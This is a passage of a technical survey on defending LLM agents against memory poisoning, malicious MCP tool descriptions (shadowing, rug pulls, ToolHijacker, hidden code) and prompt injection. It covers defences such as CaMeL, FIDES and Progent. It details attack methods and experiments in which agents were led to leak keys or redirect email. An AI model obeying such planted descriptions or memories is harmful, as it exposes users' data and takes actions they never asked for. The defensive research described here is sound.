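### Reviewing memories

A second model can review each memory before the host program stores it. Dong and colleagues tested this against MINJA with GPT-4o. A prompt that described the attack on patient records caught 261 of 270 malicious requests to the patient-record agent, but none of the 225 to the other agents. A general prompt to flag anything risky caught 82 of those 225, but it also wrongly flagged 34 of 50 honest requests in one of the patient-record tests.

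The strictest review that Torres and colleagues tested uses a seven-point checklist, which includes how far to trust the source and whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour. A second reviewer then looks for signs that an attack has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of poisoned memories stored to an average of 15%, but with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the agent still stored 77%. Adding a check when the agent retrieves memories lowered the overall attack success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests did not know about the safeguard.

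Pulipaka and colleagues show how much that knowledge can matter. They improved the assistants' instructions for rejecting false memories and then let the attack adapt. Kimi K2.6 then saved 37.5% of the memories meant to change actions, up from 2.5%. GPT-5.5 saved 7%, up from 2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still saved none.

Reviewers struggle even more with true records, because no single record contains an error. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five safeguards that Pan and colleagues tested reduced the average attack success rate only from 58.8% to 50.6%. Most of that reduction came from attacks that reordered the records.

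### Deletion and repair

Deleting a poisoned memory may leave copies behind, because the agent stores new records of the tasks that the memory influenced. When Yang and colleagues used tailored attacks, the agent retrieved at least one of these later records in 37% to 63% of the tasks where it retrieved any poisoned memory, depending on the memory system. To remove every poisoned record, a company needs to know which records the agent had read when it wrote each new one.

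Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose to weaken suspicious records instead of deleting them. Their system, DREAM, gives each record a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and ranks records by

Score(*q*, *m*ᵢ) = *w*ᵢ · cos(**v**_q, **v**ᵢ)

where the cosine measures how similar the embeddings of the request and the record are. Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to every embedding and looks for records that react unusually. It then multiplies the weight of each suspicious record by *e*^(−λ), where λ sets how fast the record fades. A record that DREAM suspects by mistake can recover its weight later.

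Liu and colleagues tested the two older attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with patient records. Without a safeguard, AgentPoison succeeded in every case and MINJA in 90.7%. DREAM reduced these rates to 2.1% and 1.6%. A-MemGuard, which looks for records that disagree with the consensus, reduced them to 65.2% and 14.4%.

It isn't obvious why DREAM detects AgentPoison's records. They lie far from the ordinary ones, but one part of DREAM's formula scores a record as healthier the less it resembles the average record. Both attacks predate DREAM, so these results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

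The office assistant's developer can take an easier precaution with `delete_customer`, the most dangerous tool, by writing its examples by hand and having the host program exclude every stored record that contains a call to it. The assistant could still take a wrong customer number from a false memory, so the user should approve each deletion.

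## Attacks through tool names and descriptions (from 2025)

The safeguards in the last three sections treat emails, web pages and stored memories as untrusted. Most of them do not cover the tool list, because in early agents the developer had written it. With MCP, the provider of an outside server writes the tool names and descriptions, and the host program typically puts them in the system prompt beside the developer's own instructions. Invariant Labs (2025) pointed out in its *MCP Security Notification* that the protocol's security model assumed these descriptions were trustworthy.

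Public registries, where anybody can publish a tool, make the assumption harder to defend. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, count more than 20,000 tools on the registry mcp.so, about a year after its launch, and over 934,000 on skillsmp within months. Researchers have studied four ways to abuse this openness:

| Attack | What the attacker writes | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
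| Persuasive wording | A flattering name or description for a working tool | Calls that would have gone to competitors |
| Planted tool | A new tool that fits a certain kind of request | A place in the search results, and then the call |
| Cross-tool attack | A description that makes claims about other tools | Influence over tools that belong to somebody else |
| Hidden code | A harmful program behind an accurate description | Access to the user's files and passwords |

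### Wording that wins the choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. They took 258 requests from BFCL and gave the model two copies of the tool that each request needed. The copies differed only in a digit at the end of the name and in the description, which the researchers edited for one copy. They ran every test in both orders because order alone has a large effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

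When the researchers added one sentence praising the function as the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible, each model used the edited copy correctly more than seven times as often as the original. They then tried other edits on ten models. The table shows how often the models used each copy correctly. The two figures in a row may not add up to 100%, because a model can use both copies correctly, or neither.

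| Edit to the description | Edited copy | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best and to deserve priority | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Several edits together | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Name of a famous company or person | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Number of users or admirers | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Longer text | 48.1% | 39.0% |

Usage examples complicate any ban on persuasion in tool descriptions because they are also good documentation. Adding one may both help the model fill in the call and win the provider customers.

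Sneh and colleagues automated the search for names and descriptions that get a tool chosen more often. Their attacker is an ordinary tool provider who can rewrite a tool's name and description but not its parameters, and who sees the competing tools, usage statistics and a sample of requests. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasts, they chose five suitable APIs and wrote 100 requests. A model then revised the target tool's name and description over ten rounds, and after each round it was given the share of requests for which the tool had been chosen.

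On average, a tool's share of requests rose from about 20% to 81.6% with DeepSeek's chat model, but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1. A fixed set of boastful sentences did better on five of the six models and reached 89.5% with Grok 3 Mini, so attackers don't need much skill. They don't need inside information either, since the automated attack won around 60% of requests without access to the requests or the competing tools, compared with around 80% with full knowledge.

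The user may not notice anything wrong. In the test of the single boastful sentence, GPT-4.1 made a correct call with at least one copy in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. Competing providers lose calls, and therefore money if they charge for each one. Sneh and colleagues compare the effect to search engine optimisation.

### A tool that the search will find

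When an agent searches a large tool library, a planted tool, like any other, must be returned by the search before the model can read its flattering description and pick it.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack named ToolHijacker around these two steps. The attacker can publish a tool but can't see the tool library, the search program, the model or users' requests. The attacker knows only what kind of task the tool should be chosen for, so they build a private imitation of the system with invented requests and tools. They then revise the tool's description until the imitation selects the tool.

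One part of the description resembles the requests, to satisfy the search, and the other is there to sway the model. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o:

| Description | Among the five search results | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Only the part for the search | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part for the model | 65% | 63% |

The part written for the model worked in 63 of the 65 cases where the search returned it, but the search failed to return it a third of the time.

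The main tests covered seven tasks in each of two libraries, with 100 requests per task. Under the version of the attack that needs no access to a model's internals, GPT-4o chose the planted tool in 96.4% of cases in a library of 199 tools and 85.1% in a library of 9,650. Across both versions and all eight models, which are now old, the lowest rate was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku on the larger library. A crude description that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded in only 0.4% of cases in the smaller library, largely because the search seldom returned it.

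The planted tool can still do what the user asked. If somebody asks about the weather, it can return the right forecast while the attacker collects the fee and whatever the user's agent put in the arguments. A judge that compares the call with the request would find no mismatch.

This probably also explains why models trained to resist injection did so badly. On the smaller library, the attack succeeded in 99.7% of cases against StruQ and 96.7% against SecAlign. Both methods train a model to ignore instructions that compete with its task, but a model that picks a weather tool for a weather question is doing its task. The harm comes later, if the owner of the chosen tool returns false results or misuses the data.

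### Changing how other tools are used

A description can also affect tools that the attacker doesn't own. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 by connecting the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The adding tool's description contained a made-up technical rule about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient.

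Invariant Labs named the general method tool poisoning and this variant shadowing. In another demonstration, a poisoned description led Cursor to read the user's private login keys and pass them as an extra argument. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog box hid most of the argument. These were single demonstrations without success rates.

Shadowing would be hard to spot in the office assistant. Suppose the developer connects a currency converter whose description contains a false rule about `reply_email`. The user asks for a reply to Priya, the assistant calls the right tool, and the log contains no call to the converter. The only trace is a wrong address, as in the mix-up between the two Priyas.

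*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar attack in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The attacker can see a trusted server's tools but not the users' requests, and tries to divert the agent to a legitimate tool with greater powers. For example, when a user asks to read a file, the agent might instead call the tool that overwrites files. One model wrote the poisoned tool's descriptions, and two others checked whether each draft worked and whether it looked suspicious.

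The test used 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark based on 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools. For some of the 12 model settings, the table compares the attack success rate, in percent, with the rate for MCPTox's handwritten descriptions.

| Model | Handwritten | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2 | 84.2 |
| o1-mini | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0 | 47.6 |
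| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 32.5 | 45.3 |

Qwen3 was much easier to divert when it was allowed to reason before answering. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their figures are mixed, since the largest Qwen3 model resisted better than the 32-billion-parameter one. They also note that attack texts written for tool results work far less well in tool descriptions. A model's score on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which plants text in results, is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists attacks through descriptions.

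### Companion tools that take or change data

Some poisoned descriptions appear to offer help. In *Les Dissonances*, a study presented in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues disguised malicious tools as companions to popular ones. A companion's description might say that it prepares another tool's input or checks its output, which gives the agent a reason to call both. One example supposedly checked financial data but raised every stock price by 10%. Others requested private details, such as the user's location, as if the job required them.

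The researchers' software, Chord, generated companions for 66 real tools from the libraries of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. For each tool, Chord tried five times to get the agent to call the companion before the real tool and five times to get the agent to call it after. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Result in at least one attempt | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
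| The agent called the companion | 50 |
| The companion obtained the other tool's data | 48 |
| The companion changed the input or the result | 45 |

The table counts how many of these 66 tools, none of them malicious or faulty, a malicious companion tool could exploit. One success in five attempts was enough to count. That low bar doesn't explain the first row, because for at least half of the affected tools in each library, the agent called the companion first in all five attempts. Changing data was less reliable. The researchers picked the 66 from 281 tools partly because they were free and easy to set up, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

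The attack failed more often with weaker models. The agent called the companion tool first in 75.2% of attempts with GPT-4o and in 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout, which often missed the supposed connection between the tools.

Older safeguards made little difference in a smaller test on ten tools. The agent called the companion first in 78% of attempts without a safeguard, 60% with spotlighting and 77% with an injection detector. The researchers applied both safeguards to what tools return, but the misleading text was in the tools' descriptions.

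### Harmful code behind an honest description

An attacker can also put harmful code in a tool without manipulating the model. Hu and colleagues studied tools that have accurate descriptions but whose code does something extra when the agent calls them. The attacker only has to publish the tool and wait for a user to install it. Many tools run on the user's computer with the agent's access to files, so the extra code can copy passwords, delete the agent's memory or encrypt documents.

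The researchers listed 13 such behaviours and had coding models write the programs. Testing software ran each program in a controlled environment and kept it only if it did the intended damage and differed enough from earlier ones. This produced 1,300 harmful programs, 100 for each behaviour. The researchers then inserted these programs into 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one did both its advertised job and the hidden one.

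Safety training in the coding models didn't prevent this. A working program cost, on average, between 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

In this attack, the agent picks a suitable tool and fills in the arguments correctly, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would be just as vulnerable. Where the tool's code runs matters more, because a tool on a remote server can't read the user's files and receives only what the agent sends.

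### What the registries contain

Hu and colleagues collected 10,573 real tools with public code from three registries. About 88% have fewer than 100 lines, so a programmer could read most of them in a few minutes, but registries seldom require anyone to read them. Li, Cui and colleagues found that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models and tools, let developers publish tools without vetting, and that LangChain's and LlamaIndex's rules for contributors were too general to filter out malicious tools.

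These studies measure how many tools an attacker could imitate or exploit, not how many public tools are already malicious. Hu and colleagues treated the tools they collected as harmless.

At least one malicious server has reached real users. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, so a developer who tested one and read its description would have been right to approve it.

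### Approval and later changes

A server can also change a tool's description after a user has approved it. When the host program later requests the tool list again, the server returns a different description under the same name. The approval still stands, so the model now acts on text the user has never seen. Invariant Labs described this in 2025 as a "rug pull". Combined with shadowing, it would let a forgotten converter redirect the office assistant's email months after installation. Willison traced such attacks to a basic weakness of language models, which "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

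Tools on web pages do not need even the first approval. WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a website offer tools to visiting agents. An agent may be working inside the user's logged-in session, and the available tools can change while it works. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation for Microsoft (Huang, 2025), listed attacks through tool descriptions among the risks. In June 2026, Google's site for web programmers, Chrome for Developers (2026), warned of "malicious manifests", meaning tool definitions with hidden instructions in names, parameters or descriptions, and said that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself.

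The page advises agent developers to scan descriptions before running any tool, limit the agent to websites that the task requires, and confirm actions with the user. It also advises them to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or annotations clearly state otherwise, but a malicious site can mislead them because it writes both. Chrome for Developers asks site owners to mark tools that return other people's content as untrusted, which helps only on honest sites. WebMCP was still in a public trial in October 2026, and Chrome for Developers described it as subject to change.

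### Fixed versions, signatures and review

Pinning is the direct answer to changed descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the host program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. With *n* for the name, *d* for the description and σ for the schema, it later accepts the tool only if

H(*n*, *d*, σ) = H(*n*₀, *d*₀, σ₀)

where the values on the right are those the user approved. The schema belongs in the fingerprint because some of the companion tools in *Les Dissonances* hid their requests for private data in the descriptions of parameters.

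Pinning a tool's description prevents silent changes to it, but doesn't help if the description was poisoned from the start. If the tool runs on the user's computer, the developer can also pin its code, which would have protected users of an older version of postmark-mcp. But a remote provider can change a tool's code at any time without changing its description. Honest providers also update their tools, so a strict host program will keep prompting users for approval, and they may stop reading what they approve.

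A digital signature proves that a tool came from a certain publisher and that nobody altered it on the way. This protects users from impostors, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious tool.

Reviewers can catch crude attacks if they see the full text, and Invariant Labs recommends that host programs show users everything the model reads. Cursor showed its users only a simplified version. ToolHijacker's descriptions are much harder to recognise because they are about as long as ordinary ones and stay on the subject. Reviewers can also miss text that loads only at run time. Li, Cui and colleagues built tools that came with a harmless description and then loaded the real one from a server.

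### Scanning

Automatic scanners also often miss attacks in well-written text. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds on seven ToolHijacker descriptions per library. One, which checks whether a text disrupts a known instruction, missed all of them. The best result came from a scanner that looks for unlikely strings of words, but it still missed four of seven. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, Tencent's scanner flagged as little as 0.3% of the automated descriptions. A differently designed check that also used a language model flagged 22% to 31%.

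Scanners that read program code have a different trade-off. The first column of figures below shows the share of altered tools each scanner missed, averaged over the 13 behaviours in Hu and colleagues' results. The second shows the share of 1,147 ordinary code repositories it wrongly flagged.

| Scanner | Altered tools missed | Ordinary repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | almost 100% | 0% |
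| Semgrep | 57% | 17% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 14% | 63% |
| All six together | 8% | 66% |

The six together were right in 81.4% of cases, but a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher because 86% of the samples were malicious. On a real registry, where most tools are presumably honest, two false alarms for every three repositories would make the combination useless as an automatic filter. Cisco's scanner is more practical as a first check because it rarely raises a false alarm, though the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a tool is safe.

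### Neutral rewriting

The host program can counter boastful descriptions without a scanner by having a model rewrite every description in a factual style before the agent reads it. Sneh and colleagues tested this defense, and the results below show the percentage of requests for which the agent chose the promoted tool. Without an attack, the agent would choose each tool about 20% of the time.

| Model | Fixed boasts | Fixed boasts, rewritten | Automated attack | Automated attack, rewritten | Attack adapted to rewriting |
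|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 68.6 | 30.2 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1 | 21.3 | 48.6 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 | 37.5 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.1 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 27.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.2 | 32.7 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 46.7 |

Rewriting the tool descriptions removed most of the advantage of the fixed boasts. It was less effective against the automated attack, and with Llama and Qwen an attacker who practised against the rewriting kept the full advantage. This may be partly because the rewriting left tool names unchanged, including names that advertise a tool as the best. Host programs could also assign neutral names and shuffle the list so that no provider always comes first.

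The model that rewrites a poisoned description has to read it, and might follow the instructions in it. The model might also delete a useful warning, such as the instruction not to use `create_ticket` for customer outages. Rewriting also can't help against MalTool's programs, because their descriptions are already accurate.

The office assistant needs only five tools, so its developer can avoid most of these problems by writing every name and description by hand and pinning the code behind them. If staff later ask for a currency converter from a public registry, the developer should give it to a separate agent that has no access to email or customer records. A poisoned description then couldn't make that agent redirect `reply_email` or call `delete_customer`, because it would have neither tool. The converter's code should also run somewhere without access to the company's files, since a separate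 prompt doesn't stop a program from reading files on the same computer.

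## Checking each call outside the model (from 2025)

If the toner advertisement leads the office assistant's model to write `delete_customer(customer_id="C-1042")`, the record isn't deleted until the host program runs the call. Training and detectors are meant to stop the model from writing such calls. In 2025, several research groups assumed instead that the model would sometimes make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions, so they had ordinary software make the final decision on whether to run each call. Jing and colleagues describe this shift as separating the brain from the hands.

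Host programs already checked calls against a schema. The newer checks also use information about where a value came from and what the user asked for. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the aim as the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

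### A rule for replies

Suppose the developer adds one rule to the office assistant's host program. A reply may go only to an address that the user named, or to the sender of the message that it answers. Write *N*(*u*) for the addresses in the user's request and sender(*m*) for the address that the mail service records for message *m*. The host program runs a `reply_email` call only if

recipient ∈ *N*(*u*) ∪ {sender(message_id)}

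The check compares strings, so no text can talk it into an exception.

The rule stops the attack in which a stranger's email gives a false new address for Priya. The email may lead the model to put the attacker's address in its reply to m-208, but the host program blocks the reply because the user never typed that address and m-208 came from a different one. It would also block the reply if a poisoned currency converter had caused the change, because the check doesn't depend on why the address is wrong. The rule also catches the first mix-up between the two Priyas, in which the model answered Priya Nair's message but filled in Priya Shah's address.

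It also blocks some legitimate work. Suppose Priya's email gives the address of Tom, who repairs the printers, and the user writes, "Please answer Priya and let Tom know too." Tom's address comes from the body of an email, so the host program refuses a reply the user wanted. It can then ask the user to confirm the address.

The rule still allows a reply to the wrong person if the model picks Priya Shah's message in the first place, because her address is the correct one for that message. An attacker can use the same gap by asking for a reply to their own email. For example, the toner advertisement could include an instruction to reply with the text of a client's contract from the same mailbox, and the rule would allow it because the reply goes to the message's sender. To stop this, the host program has to track where the reply's text came from as well as where it is going.

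### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in March 2025, keeps that kind of record for every value. It builds on the dual LLM pattern (LLM stands for large language model), which Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and can request tools but never reads outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the steps, which would handle the printer request like this:

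1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool definitions, but no emails. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
found = search_emails(query="Priya printer")
msg = ask_reader("Which message reports the printer?", found)
create_ticket(title="Third-floor printer jammed", priority="normal")
reply_email(message_id=msg.id, recipient=msg.sender,
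            body="I have reported the printer to the support desk.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that executes the program, runs the search and stores the emails under the name `found`. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. The reading model gets the question and the emails. It returns an answer in a fixed format, here an identifier and an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so `msg.sender` still carries the tag of the emails.
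5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call and its tags to a policy. This is a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" and a reason.

The advertisement can't cause a deletion, because the plan contains no deletion and the model that reads the advertisement can't add one. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in such a system can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer can still do harm, since the reading model might pick the advertisement as the message about the printer, and Priya's reply would then go to the advertiser. A policy can limit this kind of damage, for instance by blocking any text addressed to someone who isn't one of its permitted readers.

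Tags can miss information that leaks through the plan's branches. Suppose a plan sends a supplier one fixed sentence if a client's email mentions bankruptcy and another if it doesn't. Neither sentence contains any of the client's words, so neither carries the email's tag, but the supplier can tell from the sentence it receives whether the email mentioned bankruptcy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* demonstrates this leak in a system whose tags follow data but not the choice between branches.

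### CaMeL on newer models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) retested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to two to four specialised agents. They switched off all policies, so the results show only the effect of separating planning from reading. Each figure is the attack success rate over 949 cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
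|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but these were fixed attacks, and it may still give way to adaptive ones.

All the attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database record contains a planted request to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pastes the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, which treats the whole instruction as coming from its user and plans the extra email. The researchers' extension passes instructions and data through separate parameters, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends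 on a tool's output. The office assistant's developer would need a similar precaution after moving the currency converter to a separate agent, because the converter's answer could otherwise become an instruction to the agent that handles email.

On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The extension lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Developers must also describe the format of every result in the tool definitions, because the planning model has to process results it never sees. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than prompt warnings and filters, because CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary calls.

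Checking each call before it runs also can't detect a missing call. If the user says "Report any outage that customers mention", a plan that only answers the customers passes every check. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by examining the whole plan, written as a program, before any tool runs. Their software maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules such as "every path eventually calls `create_incident`". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the software sometimes rejects a safe plan.

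### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every value two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines values *x* and *y* into *z*, the result is trusted only if both parts are, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

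Two policies use these labels. The first allows a call with real consequences only if the model chose it before reading any untrusted text. The second allows the agent to send data *d* to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these policies. If the toner advertisement contains a request for a client's contract, sending it to the advertiser fails both policies, because the model has read the advertisement and the advertiser isn't a permitted reader. If the user asks the assistant to send the contract to an accountant, the first policy can allow it.

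FIDES hides untrusted text in variables so that one stranger's email doesn't block everything afterwards. The planning model can use a second model to answer a narrow question about a variable, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack. The planning model can also read the variable directly, but the planning model then loses its trusted status for later calls.

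Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The second column excludes attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
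| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Policy checks stopped every attack even on the basic agent, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in three of the four settings. Hiding text in variables restored much of the lost task completion, except in travel. Better planning helps too, since FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the reasoning model o1.

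The zeros depend on accurate labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. A company has to decide for itself which fields outsiders can write to, and an attacker can exploit any field that it wrongly trusts. In an email, the company can trust the sender's address if the mail server has authenticated it, but not the text of the message.

### Written permissions

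*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to limit which calls an agent may make in the current task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the host program refuses any call that no rule allows. A model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

Attackers could try to influence those changes, so a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules *P* with the proposed rules *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only if

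*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The model can narrow a task's rules without approval, but any other change needs it. In the printer task, the first rules might allow a reply to anyone. Once the search returns m-208, the model can narrow them to allow replies only to Priya Nair's address. If the advertisement leads the model to add `delete_customer`, the solver detects that the permissions have grown, and the host program asks for approval. The developer can also write permanent rules, such as the rule for replies, that a task's own rules can't loosen.

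With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility close to that of the unprotected agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures are pessimistic because the host program approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few expansions to read.

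Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions looked right for the task. Progent shares this weakness with the models that ToolHijacker attacked, because a rule that permits such a tool also permits the attack.

### Fewer tools and fixed patterns

Progent applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The tool filter from the original AgentDojo tests applies it more simply, by showing the model only the tools that a request needs. In Costa and colleagues' comparison, 20 attacks succeeded with the filter, compared with 152 against the basic agent. Half of the 20 were in banking, where a tool for paying the user's bill can also send money to an attacker.

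Showing fewer tools also saved about 4,000 tokens of tool definitions in Wang's experiments, without making the agents much worse at finding the right tool. Developers can set a fixed limit, for example by using OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting to restrict the tools an agent imports from an MCP server.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs that a developer can choose from. The last column gives what an attacker's text can still do.

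| Pattern | How the agent works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | The text can't affect the model's choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its calls before it reads outside text | False contents in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | A false answer about that document |
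| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through variable names | False contents in a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | False values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The host program removes text once the agent has used it | Influence on the steps before removal |

The action selector is the safest but the most limited. It could send users to the right page of a help site, but it couldn't find Priya's message and answer it. For an assistant with access to email and a calendar, the researchers consider the second, fourth and fifth patterns. In all three, an attacker can still change the text of an email that the agent was going to send anyway.

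### Willison's three-part rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler rule for the many people who connect their own tools and can't rewrite the agent. An agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If it has all three, an attacker can plant a request in the untrusted content and have the agent send out the private data.

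The office assistant breaks the rule with only two tools. `search_emails` gives it both private messages and text from strangers, and `reply_email` sends text out. Its developer could have it save replies as drafts for the user to send, or allow replies only to company addresses. Willison also counts less obvious channels as outside communication, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen text. A single tool can also combine all three abilities. GitHub's MCP server could read issues that anyone could post, access private projects and publish changes.

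Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers found this kind of leak. The vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave, so removing one of the three abilities works in practice. But no vendor does this for a user who combines MCP servers from several companies.

The rule addresses data theft, but attacks can do other kinds of harm. An agent that reads email from strangers and can delete customer records is dangerous even if it can't send data anywhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle covers that case because it applies to any harmful side effect, including deletion.

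### Asking a person

Most of these systems ask the user when a rule can't determine whether to allow a call. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these requests on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. The same agent with labels and policy checks needed 32, and FIDES needed 19, with similar task completion.

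Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each call. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted, and the agent then carries out all ten. The user is interrupted once instead of ten times, but if an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the user has approved that job too.

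There is little evidence on how carefully people check an agent's requests. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading. They cite studies from 2011 and 2016, which predate these agents. Their experiments assume that a human would stop every harmful call, so the absence of successful attacks does not show how a tired reviewer would perform. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider overloaded reviewers a safety risk in themselves.

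Reviewers need the relevant facts as well as the time to read them. The Cursor dialog box hid most of a poisoned argument, so even a careful user would have missed the attack. When an agent tries to reply to an unusual address, a useful approval prompt would show the full address and its source, a stranger's email. The labels in FIDES and the tags in CaMeL could supply that information, and an attacker can't edit them.

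### Calls that the system can take back

A host program can also delay the effect of a call until the task is finished. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat calls differently according to whether anyone can undo them:

- A reversible call runs at once, and the host program undoes it if the task fails. The office assistant's `create_ticket` would qualify if the host program could close the ticket again.
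- A bufferable call, such as a change to a local file, waits until the end of the task. The host program then applies or discards it.
- An irreversible call also waits. The agent receives a note that its email is in a queue, and the email leaves only when the host program has accepted the whole task.

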